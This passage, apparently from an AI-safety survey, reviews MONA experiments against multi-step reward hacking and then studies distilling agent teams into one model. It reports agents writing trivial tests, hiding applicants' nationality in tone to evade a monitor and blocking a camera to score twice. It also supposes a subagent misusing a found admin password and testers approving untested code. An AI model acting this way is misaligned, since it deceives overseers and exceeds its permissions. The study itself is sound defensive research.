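*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested approval training at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training optimizes only one step ahead, but the overseer considers the future when rating each step.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are each useless alone but together earn an undeserved reward. In the two language-model experiments, the ordinary agents received the same rewards for each step as the MONA agents. The only difference was whether a later reward could reinforce an earlier step. The experiments therefore test more than Ought's distinction between process and outcome, because an agent that gets feedback on its process can still learn to hack if the reward for the outcome also reinforces the steps that prepared it.

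#### Writing tests and code

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An unmodified copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to rate how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

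After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Later it often wrote code that always returned the same value. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests and used Python's sorting function. It earned less reward in training but did better on tests that the researchers had kept back.

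#### Reviewing loan applications

In the second environment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the invented data, the reward always favoured accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones. The rewarded decision matched whether income exceeded expenses in only 70% of cases.

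The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a teacher who earned $355 a year more than she spent as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio" if she was Welsh and "very little disposable income" if she was English. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the agent's score fell sharply. The swap made no difference to the MONA agent, which got about 70% of decisions right, roughly the most possible without using nationality.

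The monitor had little effect. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They think the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

#### Blocking a camera

The third environment is a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game once it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

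The researchers also used this game to vary the training horizon, which is how far into the future rewards counted toward an action. A longer horizon made the agent better at finishing the task but also more likely to block the camera. With very noisy ratings, the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed, but there was still a range of horizons at which it did well without hacking. In a separate test, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA stopped this behavior.

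They also built an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to make two bidding agents collude. The agents tried several signals, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 to show they valued the item highly, but never settled on cooperating. Ordinary training therefore produced no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

### What MONA gives up

The MONA agent earned less reward than the ordinary RL agent in both language-model environments, but only because the ordinary agent got its extra reward by writing trivial tests and using hidden information about nationality. The researchers designed all three environments so that the strategies MONA rules out were bad ones. The results therefore don't show how much worse MONA would do on tasks where a surprising strategy is a good one.

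Farquhar and colleagues expect agents trained with MONA to miss some good actions that an overseer wouldn't recognize as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo won a game partly because of a move that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would have given that move a low rating, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

The agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose A is the reward that would follow if an expert took over after the agent's next step. The agent then picks the best step at every point, assuming the expert would do the rest. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that does this perfectly earns at least as much reward as the expert. People also find it easier to recognise a good plan than to think of one, so an overseer can approve steps they would never have thought of.

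In January 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they thought people could still monitor and correct. They recommended it for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah discussed the paper in a blog post, *MONA*, where a reader asked for tests on tasks not chosen to encourage hacking. One of the researchers replied that the team had tried more realistic settings but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work, and that most of the team had since moved on.

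### Where the approval comes from

A step must be rated on whether it looks good, not on its outcome. Another version of the loan task shows why. A frozen copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the summary's rating. The agent soon learned to steer the frozen copy through tone, and its summaries again carried hidden information about nationality, even though training still optimized only one step ahead.

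This rules out several popular ways to rate steps automatically, because they base a step's rating on later results. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an amplified overseer who gets ratings from a prediction market, where traders bet on how well a step will turn out. Traders who spotted the hidden nationality would expect a high reward and bet on it, with no reason to report the trick. Copies of a model could make the same mistake if the overseer asked them to predict the score. The overseer should instead ask whether the step is a sensible way to do the task.

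Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing perfect ratings in the camera game with ratings from a simple learned model:

| Training | Runs that blocked the camera and scored twice | Runs that behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect ratings | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned ratings (best result) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use data released by Farquhar and colleagues, so they aren't an independent replication. The last row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The agent in that run failed at nearly everything and so had little chance to hack, which means the result doesn't show that learned ratings are safe. Heath points out that longer training might produce either a competent agent or a hacking one.

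### Step rewards for agents that use tools

The language-model tasks in these experiments had two steps each, and the camera game had at most 50 simple moves. None of the experiments involved an agent working for hours with tools.

Some training methods for tool-using agents reward individual steps to improve performance. Sun and colleagues' folding agent, for example, improved by a few percentage points when training rewarded good branching as well as the final result. The gains show that feedback on steps can help an agent learn, but provide little evidence about whether it would prevent reward hacking.

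In the comments on the blog post, one of the researchers described how MONA might train an agent to use a computer. The overseer would see the task so far and the immediate effect of each step. An overseer who carelessly approved a click on a restaurant's "Menu" link when the agent should have clicked "Book" could approve going back at the next step, so the agent might be inefficient but would still get a table. A step should also be much larger than one click, perhaps a hundred clicks. For harder tasks, another commenter who had worked on the project suggested having copies of the agent debate which of two steps is better while a person judges. A model would learn to imitate the person's verdicts and provide the ratings, but the person would keep judging throughout training.

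### What approval does not prevent

MONA does not protect against reward hacking within a single step. In the coding environment, an agent sometimes wrote honest tests and then code that just listed the expected answers. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. They argue that such tricks are easier to spot and fix than schemes spread over many steps, and that designers should make each step small enough for an overseer to judge accurately. Letting the agent explain a step helps the overseer understand unfamiliar ideas, but also gives the agent a chance to persuade the overseer to approve a bad one.

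Even the coding result depends partly on the overseer's preferences. Trivial tests are correct, so a rating based only on correctness would have given the MONA agent no reason to avoid them. In an interview with Filan (2025), co-author David Lindner said the model that rated the tests probably also favoured more thorough ones, and that the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. He considers this preference realistic, because a person would also find ten identical tests odd. But it means the bad first step has to look at least slightly worse than the good one, because if the two look equally good, training won't push the agent towards either.

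Filan also raised the researcher Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer who rates a step by imagining its consequences can be wrong about them. For example, an overseer might approve the first paragraph of a book an AI system is writing because they imagine a bestseller, when the book is turning into propaganda. The agent would then earn approval for the start of a long-term plan. MONA also does not remove goals that an agent has picked up elsewhere. An agent with such a goal could use a single approved step to commit itself to a later course of action.

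For the migration task, the trainer could make writing the comparison program one step and writing the conversion script another, and reward only the script step for passing the comparison. Each batch of records could be a single step, since a program can check it and the agent can redo it. Preparing the emails and sending them should be separate steps, and the overseer should rate the sending before it happens.

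The trainer can still compare all 40,000 records at the end to check whether the overseer's ratings were good. But if they train 50 agents and keep the one with the best final score, they are selecting for results again, and the winner may be the agent that happened to write the weakest comparison. The trainer should therefore make the final comparison with a program that the agents neither wrote nor could change.

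## Distilling the work of several agents into one model

By now the company in the migration task might have a team of agents that works well: an orchestrator that writes briefs, subagents that copy records and change code, and an auditor that inspects each result. The company could then train a single model to do the whole job by imitating the team's successful migrations. In iterated amplification, each round ends with this distillation step.

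### Why distil a team

The usual reason to distill a team of agents into one model is to cut the cost of running it. In *Chain-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) distilled OAgents, an open-source team of agents for web research. On ten questions from GAIA, a test of research with tools, the team used an average of 156,400 tokens and the distilled model used 24,047, or 85% fewer. But someone has to run the team first to produce the training data. At 156,400 tokens each, the 16,433 runs that Li and colleagues kept for web research and question answering would take about 2.6 billion tokens, and the distilled model would have to do roughly 19,000 tasks to save that many. This estimate is rough because many of the training questions were probably easier than GAIA's, and because the agents also produced runs that the researchers threw away.

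Iterated amplification needs distillation even more. In Cotra's idealised cycle, distillation keeps the work for each question to one overseer and five calls to the latest model, whereas by the fourth round each question would otherwise need a team of 781.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2027; released in September 2026) lists three purposes for distilling agents: making them cheaper to run, giving an open model some of the abilities of a closed one, and letting an agent improve from its own experience. Iterated amplification serves the third purpose, but most existing systems serve the first two and train a small model on the work of larger ones. The small model succeeds if it comes close to its teacher. In iterated amplification, the student must outperform the single copies that made up the team, so it can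 fall somewhat short of the whole team and still be an improvement.

### From a team's logs to training examples

Li and colleagues went through five steps:

1. Run the team on tasks with known answers, and record which agent acted, what it was working from and what it produced.
2. Filter the runs. The researchers removed those with fewer than five steps, wrong answers, repeated tool inputs or ignored instructions. They also favoured runs in which an agent reflected on the work, especially if a checking agent doubted the first answer and the team then corrected it.
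3. Flatten each run into one sequence. Labels mark each part as a plan, a thought, a tool call, an observation, a reflection or the answer.
4. Train the student to predict the sequence token by token, leaving out the observations.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning. The student attempts tasks with real tools and earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For programming and maths, its code also has to be in the right format.

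With q for the task, τ_t for token t of the sequence, O for the observation tokens and π for the probability the student gives a token, the loss in step 4 is

L = −Σ_{t∉O} log π(τ_t | τ_{<t}, q)

The observations stay in the student's context, but the student isn't trained to produce them. *OmniGAIA* (2026), on agents that work with several kinds of media, does the same to stop the model from memorising what the environment returns. In the migration task, a student trained to produce the observations would practise guessing how many records the database contains instead of learning to run the count.

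The filter needs evidence of success that doesn't come from the agent. For its training runs on command-line tasks, *ZGCM-1* (2026) ran each task's tests after the agent submitted its work, whatever the agent claimed. Of the 11,653 usable runs by Claude Opus 4.6, 3,165 failed. The dataset includes the failed runs, labeled as failures, so developers can decide whether to train on them.

Flattening also changes how much information each agent appears to have. The billing subagent works from its brief, but in the flattened sequence its commands follow everything that the orchestrator and the other subagents wrote. Suppose the brief left out that the new database stores renewal times in universal time, and the subagent wrote code that charges customers in Tokyo a day early. The subagent had no way to avoid the mistake, but the student's context includes the missing fact 60 steps earlier, so the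 student learns to write code that ignores it. If the final test compares only monthly totals, the filter will keep this run.

It also brings back the long context that the team had divided up. Li and colleagues' training runs had 5 to 20 steps, in sequences of at most about 32,000 tokens. A flattened 200-step migration would probably be many times longer. A developer could shorten it by replacing finished branches with summaries, as in context folding, but the student's context would then include only what the summaries kept from those branches.

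### What the distilled models could do

The 16,433 runs trained the models for web research and question answering. A separate set for programming and maths had 59,929 runs according to the paper's table and about 47,000 according to its text. The students were Qwen-2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter models, and its last two rows are for the version specialised for code.

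| Benchmark | Before training, without tools | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research with tools) | 6.8% | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| WebWalker (navigating websites) | 3.1% | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure information) | 0.6% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5.4% | 16.3% | 18.0% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 10.0% | 31.0% | 59.8% |
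| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 28.1% | 43.1% | 47.9% |

On web tasks, nearly all of the gain came with imitation, although some of it must come just from having tools. In competition maths, reinforcement learning added more than imitation did.

OAgents, running on GPT-4.1, scored 58.3% on GAIA. This version of the benchmark has 103 questions, so the distilled model got only three fewer right than the team. It is less clear that the teamwork in the training data mattered. Three other projects trained the same base model to imitate different data, and their models scored between 35.0% and 46.6% on GAIA, compared with 50.5% here. The best of them answered four fewer questions correctly, and the datasets differed in their questions as well as in who or what answered them.

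The students also picked up habits tied to particular tools. The model trained on code could use a search tool it had never seen before when given a description of it. The model trained on web research called a Python program at the right moments but usually got the format wrong, so those calls failed.

*A²FM*, a later 32-billion-parameter model, also learns when to use tools, when to reason without them and when to answer immediately. It scored 13.4% on BrowseComp and 70.4% on AIME 2025, but its 16.7% on Humanity's Last Exam is slightly lower than the earlier model's score.

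### Distilling a debate

In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of distilling a team of agents into one model. In the main experiments, the team was five copies of one model that answered a question, read each other's reasoning and revised their answers. The tasks involved only reasoning, mostly in maths and medicine. The researchers left tools and memory to future work, so their results don't cover teams that change their environment.

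- In the simplest method, the student imitates the reasoning that led to the right answer, along with the answer.
- Another gives the student more variety. A strong model picks out up to three different correct arguments from each debate, and the student imitates them all.
- The most elaborate trains a separate model to score steps of reasoning. The student writes several answers to each question, and reinforcement learning favours those with the highest scores.

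The last method weights an answer with score R by (R − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of the student's answers to that question. Training therefore moves the student towards answers that score above its average for the question, and even a correct answer gets a negative weight if it scores below that average.

Across 120 experiments, distillation improved the students by 4.8% on average, which left them slightly behind the debating teams. Gains averaged 4–6% on the kinds of question they had trained on and 1–3% on others. Training on step scores was the most consistent method.

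Increasing the team from five agents to 10 or 20 did not further improve a student model with 0.6 billion parameters, and sometimes made it worse. A student with 8 billion parameters improved a little. This could become a problem for iterated amplification, where each round's team does harder work than the last. Unless developers also make the model larger, it has to learn more each round with the same capacity.

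### Rewriting one agent's work as teamwork

*ProST* (2025) does the opposite, turning one agent's work into training data for a team. The researchers started with 2,844 successful runs by a single agent on tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps such as email, payments and shopping. (The paper names the agent's model as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one place and Llama 3.3 70B in another.) Claude then rewrote the runs as the work of an orchestrator that sets subtasks, an executor that writes code, and a critic that steps in when the executor can't fix an error. The researchers tested the rewritten runs in AppWorld and kept 2,708.

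Small models trained on these runs made most of their mistakes in the middle subtasks. The researchers therefore introduced subtasks gradually. Training began with a few early subtasks, skipped trivial ones such as logging in, and added later ones until it covered the whole run. These are the shares of tasks completed:

| Agents and training | 7B models | 14B models |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, standard training | 24.4% | 34.5% |
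| Team, standard training | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Team, subtasks added gradually | 30.4% | 42.3% |

With standard training, the team led by only 1.2 points, or one or two tasks. Most of the gain came from the order of training, and these results don't include a single-agent system trained in that order.

The models performed better with a strong orchestrator than with a strong executor and critic. Kim and colleagues found the reverse on web research, so the best role for the strongest model probably depends on the task and the training.

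This approach helps an overseer because the trained system is still a team. Its orchestrator writes down each subtask and receives a report on the result, and both can be logged. However, Claude wrote the training handovers after the fact, from a run that had already succeeded. Testing the rewritten runs confirms that the code works, but not that the critic's advice would help an executor that was having real difficulty.

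### When the student leaves the teacher's path

A student trained only on the team's runs has never seen the consequences of its own mistakes. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in terms of the prefix, which is everything in the sequence so far. In training, the student continues from prefixes the teacher wrote, but in use it continues from its own. Suppose that in the migration task the team always investigated clashing customer IDs and never overwrote a record. If the student then overwrites 312 records, none of its training examples cover that situation.

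Teachers make mistakes too, and their recoveries are useful examples. The survey by Luo and colleagues describes a coding agent that has to adapt a program to a new version of a library. The agent replaces a removed function everywhere and passes a narrow test, but the full set of tests fails because the change broke something else. It undoes the change, makes a smaller one and passes every test. A developer would want the student to learn to run the full tests and undo a faulty change, but not to make the overly broad change in the first place.

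Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, found a simple way to separate the two. A critic model labels every step, and each step's part of the loss is multiplied by a weight w:

L = −Σ_t w_t · log π(a_t | everything before step t)

A harmful step gets w = 0, so the student doesn't learn to take it. The step stays in the context, so the student can still learn how to recover from it. This also lets developers use parts of failed runs, which they would otherwise throw away.

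The researchers trained a model with 32 billion parameters to fix software faults. Their data came from a single teacher agent, not a team.

| Training data | Faults fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
| Both sets, every step | 28.5% |
| Both sets, harmful steps in failed runs masked | 32.2% |
| Both sets, harmful steps in all runs masked | 29.4% |

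Masking scored 1.3 points higher than training only on successful runs, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.3. More surprisingly, a student trained only on failures did almost as well as one trained only on successes. Much of what a student learns from these runs must be how to navigate the code and use the tools, which failed runs also demonstrate.

#### Learning from the student's own runs

In on-policy distillation, the student does the task itself and the teacher scores what it writes. At prefix s, the signal for a token a is

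log π_T(a | s) − log π_S(a | s)

where π_T and π_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give that token. Suppose the student's script is about to overwrite a customer record. If the student gives "overwrite" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in that situation. The student gets feedback where its own choices lead, including places the teacher would never go.

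Chen and colleagues extended this by having the student try other continuations from points where it was unsure or disagreed with the teacher. Two new attempts from each of three points, plus the original run, give seven runs that share much of their text. Generating them took 19% fewer tokens than seven separate runs in a household text game and 31% fewer in a simulated shop. The success rate in the household game was 13.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary on-policy distillation.

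An agent can try again from step 80 only if the environment is as it was at step 80. To restore that state, the program can load a snapshot or repeat the first 79 steps. Repeating them works only if the environment responds the same way each time and none of the steps is irreversible. Developers who want to train this way on the migration task therefore need practice databases they can restore and a mail server that doesn't deliver messages.

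The teacher's scores also become less reliable when the student behaves very differently from the teacher. If the student has begun to repeat itself, the teacher may score further repetition as likely. Chen and colleagues added a separate correction for repetition and similar faults, which accounts for much of their headline result in maths. Their method beat ordinary on-policy distillation by 18.6 points, but by only 5.4 when both used the correction.

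The method distills one model into another and doesn't carry over directly to a team. A single model can give a probability for any next token, but an orchestrator, several subagents and an auditor have no shared probability to compare with the student's. The team could instead rate the student's step, as in training on approval, or take over from the student and show what to do next. Taking over requires the environment to be in the student's state, so a snapshot is needed again.

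### Checks that distillation can lose

A filter based on the final result keeps runs that reached it by bad means. Suppose a subagent in a practice migration finds an administrator's password in a settings file and uses it to remove a limit that was slowing the copying. Every record matches at the end, so the run passes the filter, and the student learns to use passwords it happens to find.

A team of agents can complete a run successfully without carrying out its own checks. *AgentForesight* (2026), which builds a dataset for predicting failures in teams of agents, started with 411 coding runs that it had verified as safe, then dropped 50 because the tester agent had never run the tests itself. A filter on final success would probably have kept all 50, and a student model that imitates such runs learns to approve code without testing it.

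Filtering individual steps works only as well as the critic identifies harmful ones. The critic in Slinko and colleagues' experiment flagged 4.1% of the steps in successful runs as harmful. It probably missed many others, because when people labelled 444 steps from other runs in the same dataset by hand, it caught only 28% of the ones they considered harmful. "Harmful" here meant getting in the way of the task, so a critic with those instructions might well approve the use of the administrator's password, which made the migration faster. Masking the flagged steps in successful runs also lowered the student's score from 32.2% to 29.4%, so a developer who wants cleaner training data may have to accept a weaker model.

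Even if the student still writes out a check, it may no longer be independent. In the team, the auditor starts with a fresh context that doesn't include the executor's reasoning. The student does both the work and the audit in one context, so it can carry a wrong assumption from one to the other. Li and colleagues count this shared context as an advantage, since the student doesn't have to use tokens passing messages. But Cognition's code reviewer worked best without the coding agent's context.

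Reinforcement learning can then gradually remove the checks. The reward in *Chain-of-Agents* depends on the final answer, so a check that doesn't change the answer earns no reward and uses up some of a limited number of steps. Many of the checks an overseer relies on are like this. For example, a list of changed files doesn't make a migration more accurate, but it lets someone else see what happened. Christiano and colleagues expected from the start that a distilled model would generally not follow the overseer's steps.

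Most of these experiments didn't measure whether any of this happened:

| Work | What it measured | Evidence on the student's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Correct answers, tokens, tool calls | None |
| Luo and colleagues (*AgentArk*) | Correct answers and quality of reasoning | Scores for self-checking, compared with an undistilled model |
| *ProST* | Completed tasks, computation, errors in subtasks | None |
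| Slinko and colleagues | Faults fixed | None; the critic labelled only the teacher's steps |
| Chen and colleagues | Correct answers, completed tasks, tokens | None |

In the AgentArk experiments, another model scored how well student models split problems into steps, checked intermediate results, found their own errors and stayed coherent. The score for checking rose from 2.41 without distillation to between 3.48 and 4.07 with it. According to the paper's text, training on step scores did best on all four measures, but in its table the method with several arguments scored higher on splitting problems (3.38 against 3.23) and finding errors (2.91 against 2.78).

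This is encouraging because it shows that distillation doesn't have to remove visible checking. But the comparison is with a model that wasn't distilled, so it doesn't show how much of the debate's checking survived. The judge also read only text, so it could have mistaken "Let me verify this" followed by a restatement of the same sum for a check. With an agent, an overseer can see whether it ran the test.

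A developer could measure the loss more directly by planting known faults, such as clashing customer IDs, in a set of practice migrations. Some overseers would read the team's logs and others would read the student's, all with the same time limit. If they found 90% of the faults in the team's logs but only 60% in the student's, distillation would have made the work much harder to oversee, even if both systems migrated the same number of databases correctly.

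### Leaving the checks outside the model

A developer doesn't have to put everything the team does into one model. The survey by Luo and colleagues distinguishes three places where a distilled agent can store what it has learned: the model's parameters, reusable files such as skills and memories, and the harness, the program that runs the model and handles checking, retries, recovery and similar tasks.

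For the migration task, the model could learn how to explore an old database, write conversion rules and recover from a failed batch. Facts that people may need to correct, such as the two meanings of "status", could stay in a file. The harness would compare the invoices, restrict which tables the model can change and hold the emails until someone approves them. Because a program runs these checks, the model can't skip them to save steps. The auditor could also remain a separate call with a fresh context. This gives up some of the savings, but an audit after each batch costs far less than running a whole team.

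The training data should come from runs under the same harness the student will use. Otherwise the student may learn to expect permissions it won't have, or to treat a blocked command as a fault to work around.

### A second round

None of these papers took the next step in iterated amplification, which is to build a new team from copies of the distilled model, give it harder tasks and distil its work again.

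Li and colleagues came closest when they gave their distilled model three attempts at each question and had a larger model judge which answer was best. This raised the score from 55.3% to 57.3% on GAIA and from 18.0% to 23.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. They didn't complete the round by training the model on the chosen answers. At least one of the three attempts was right for 69.9% of GAIA questions, so a perfect judge would have raised the score by 14.6 points instead of 2. A second round on these tasks would depend heavily on improving the judge.

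A second round would also show whether the loss of checks compounds. If each round kept 90% of the checks and reports that an overseer relies on, five rounds would keep 59%. The loss could also speed up, because the distilled copies write the briefs and reports that the next student learns from. If they stop mentioning time zones, the next student will have no examples of briefs that mention them. Accuracy might keep rising even as checks disappear, so a developer would have to repeat the test with planted faults after every round, before using the new model to build the next team.
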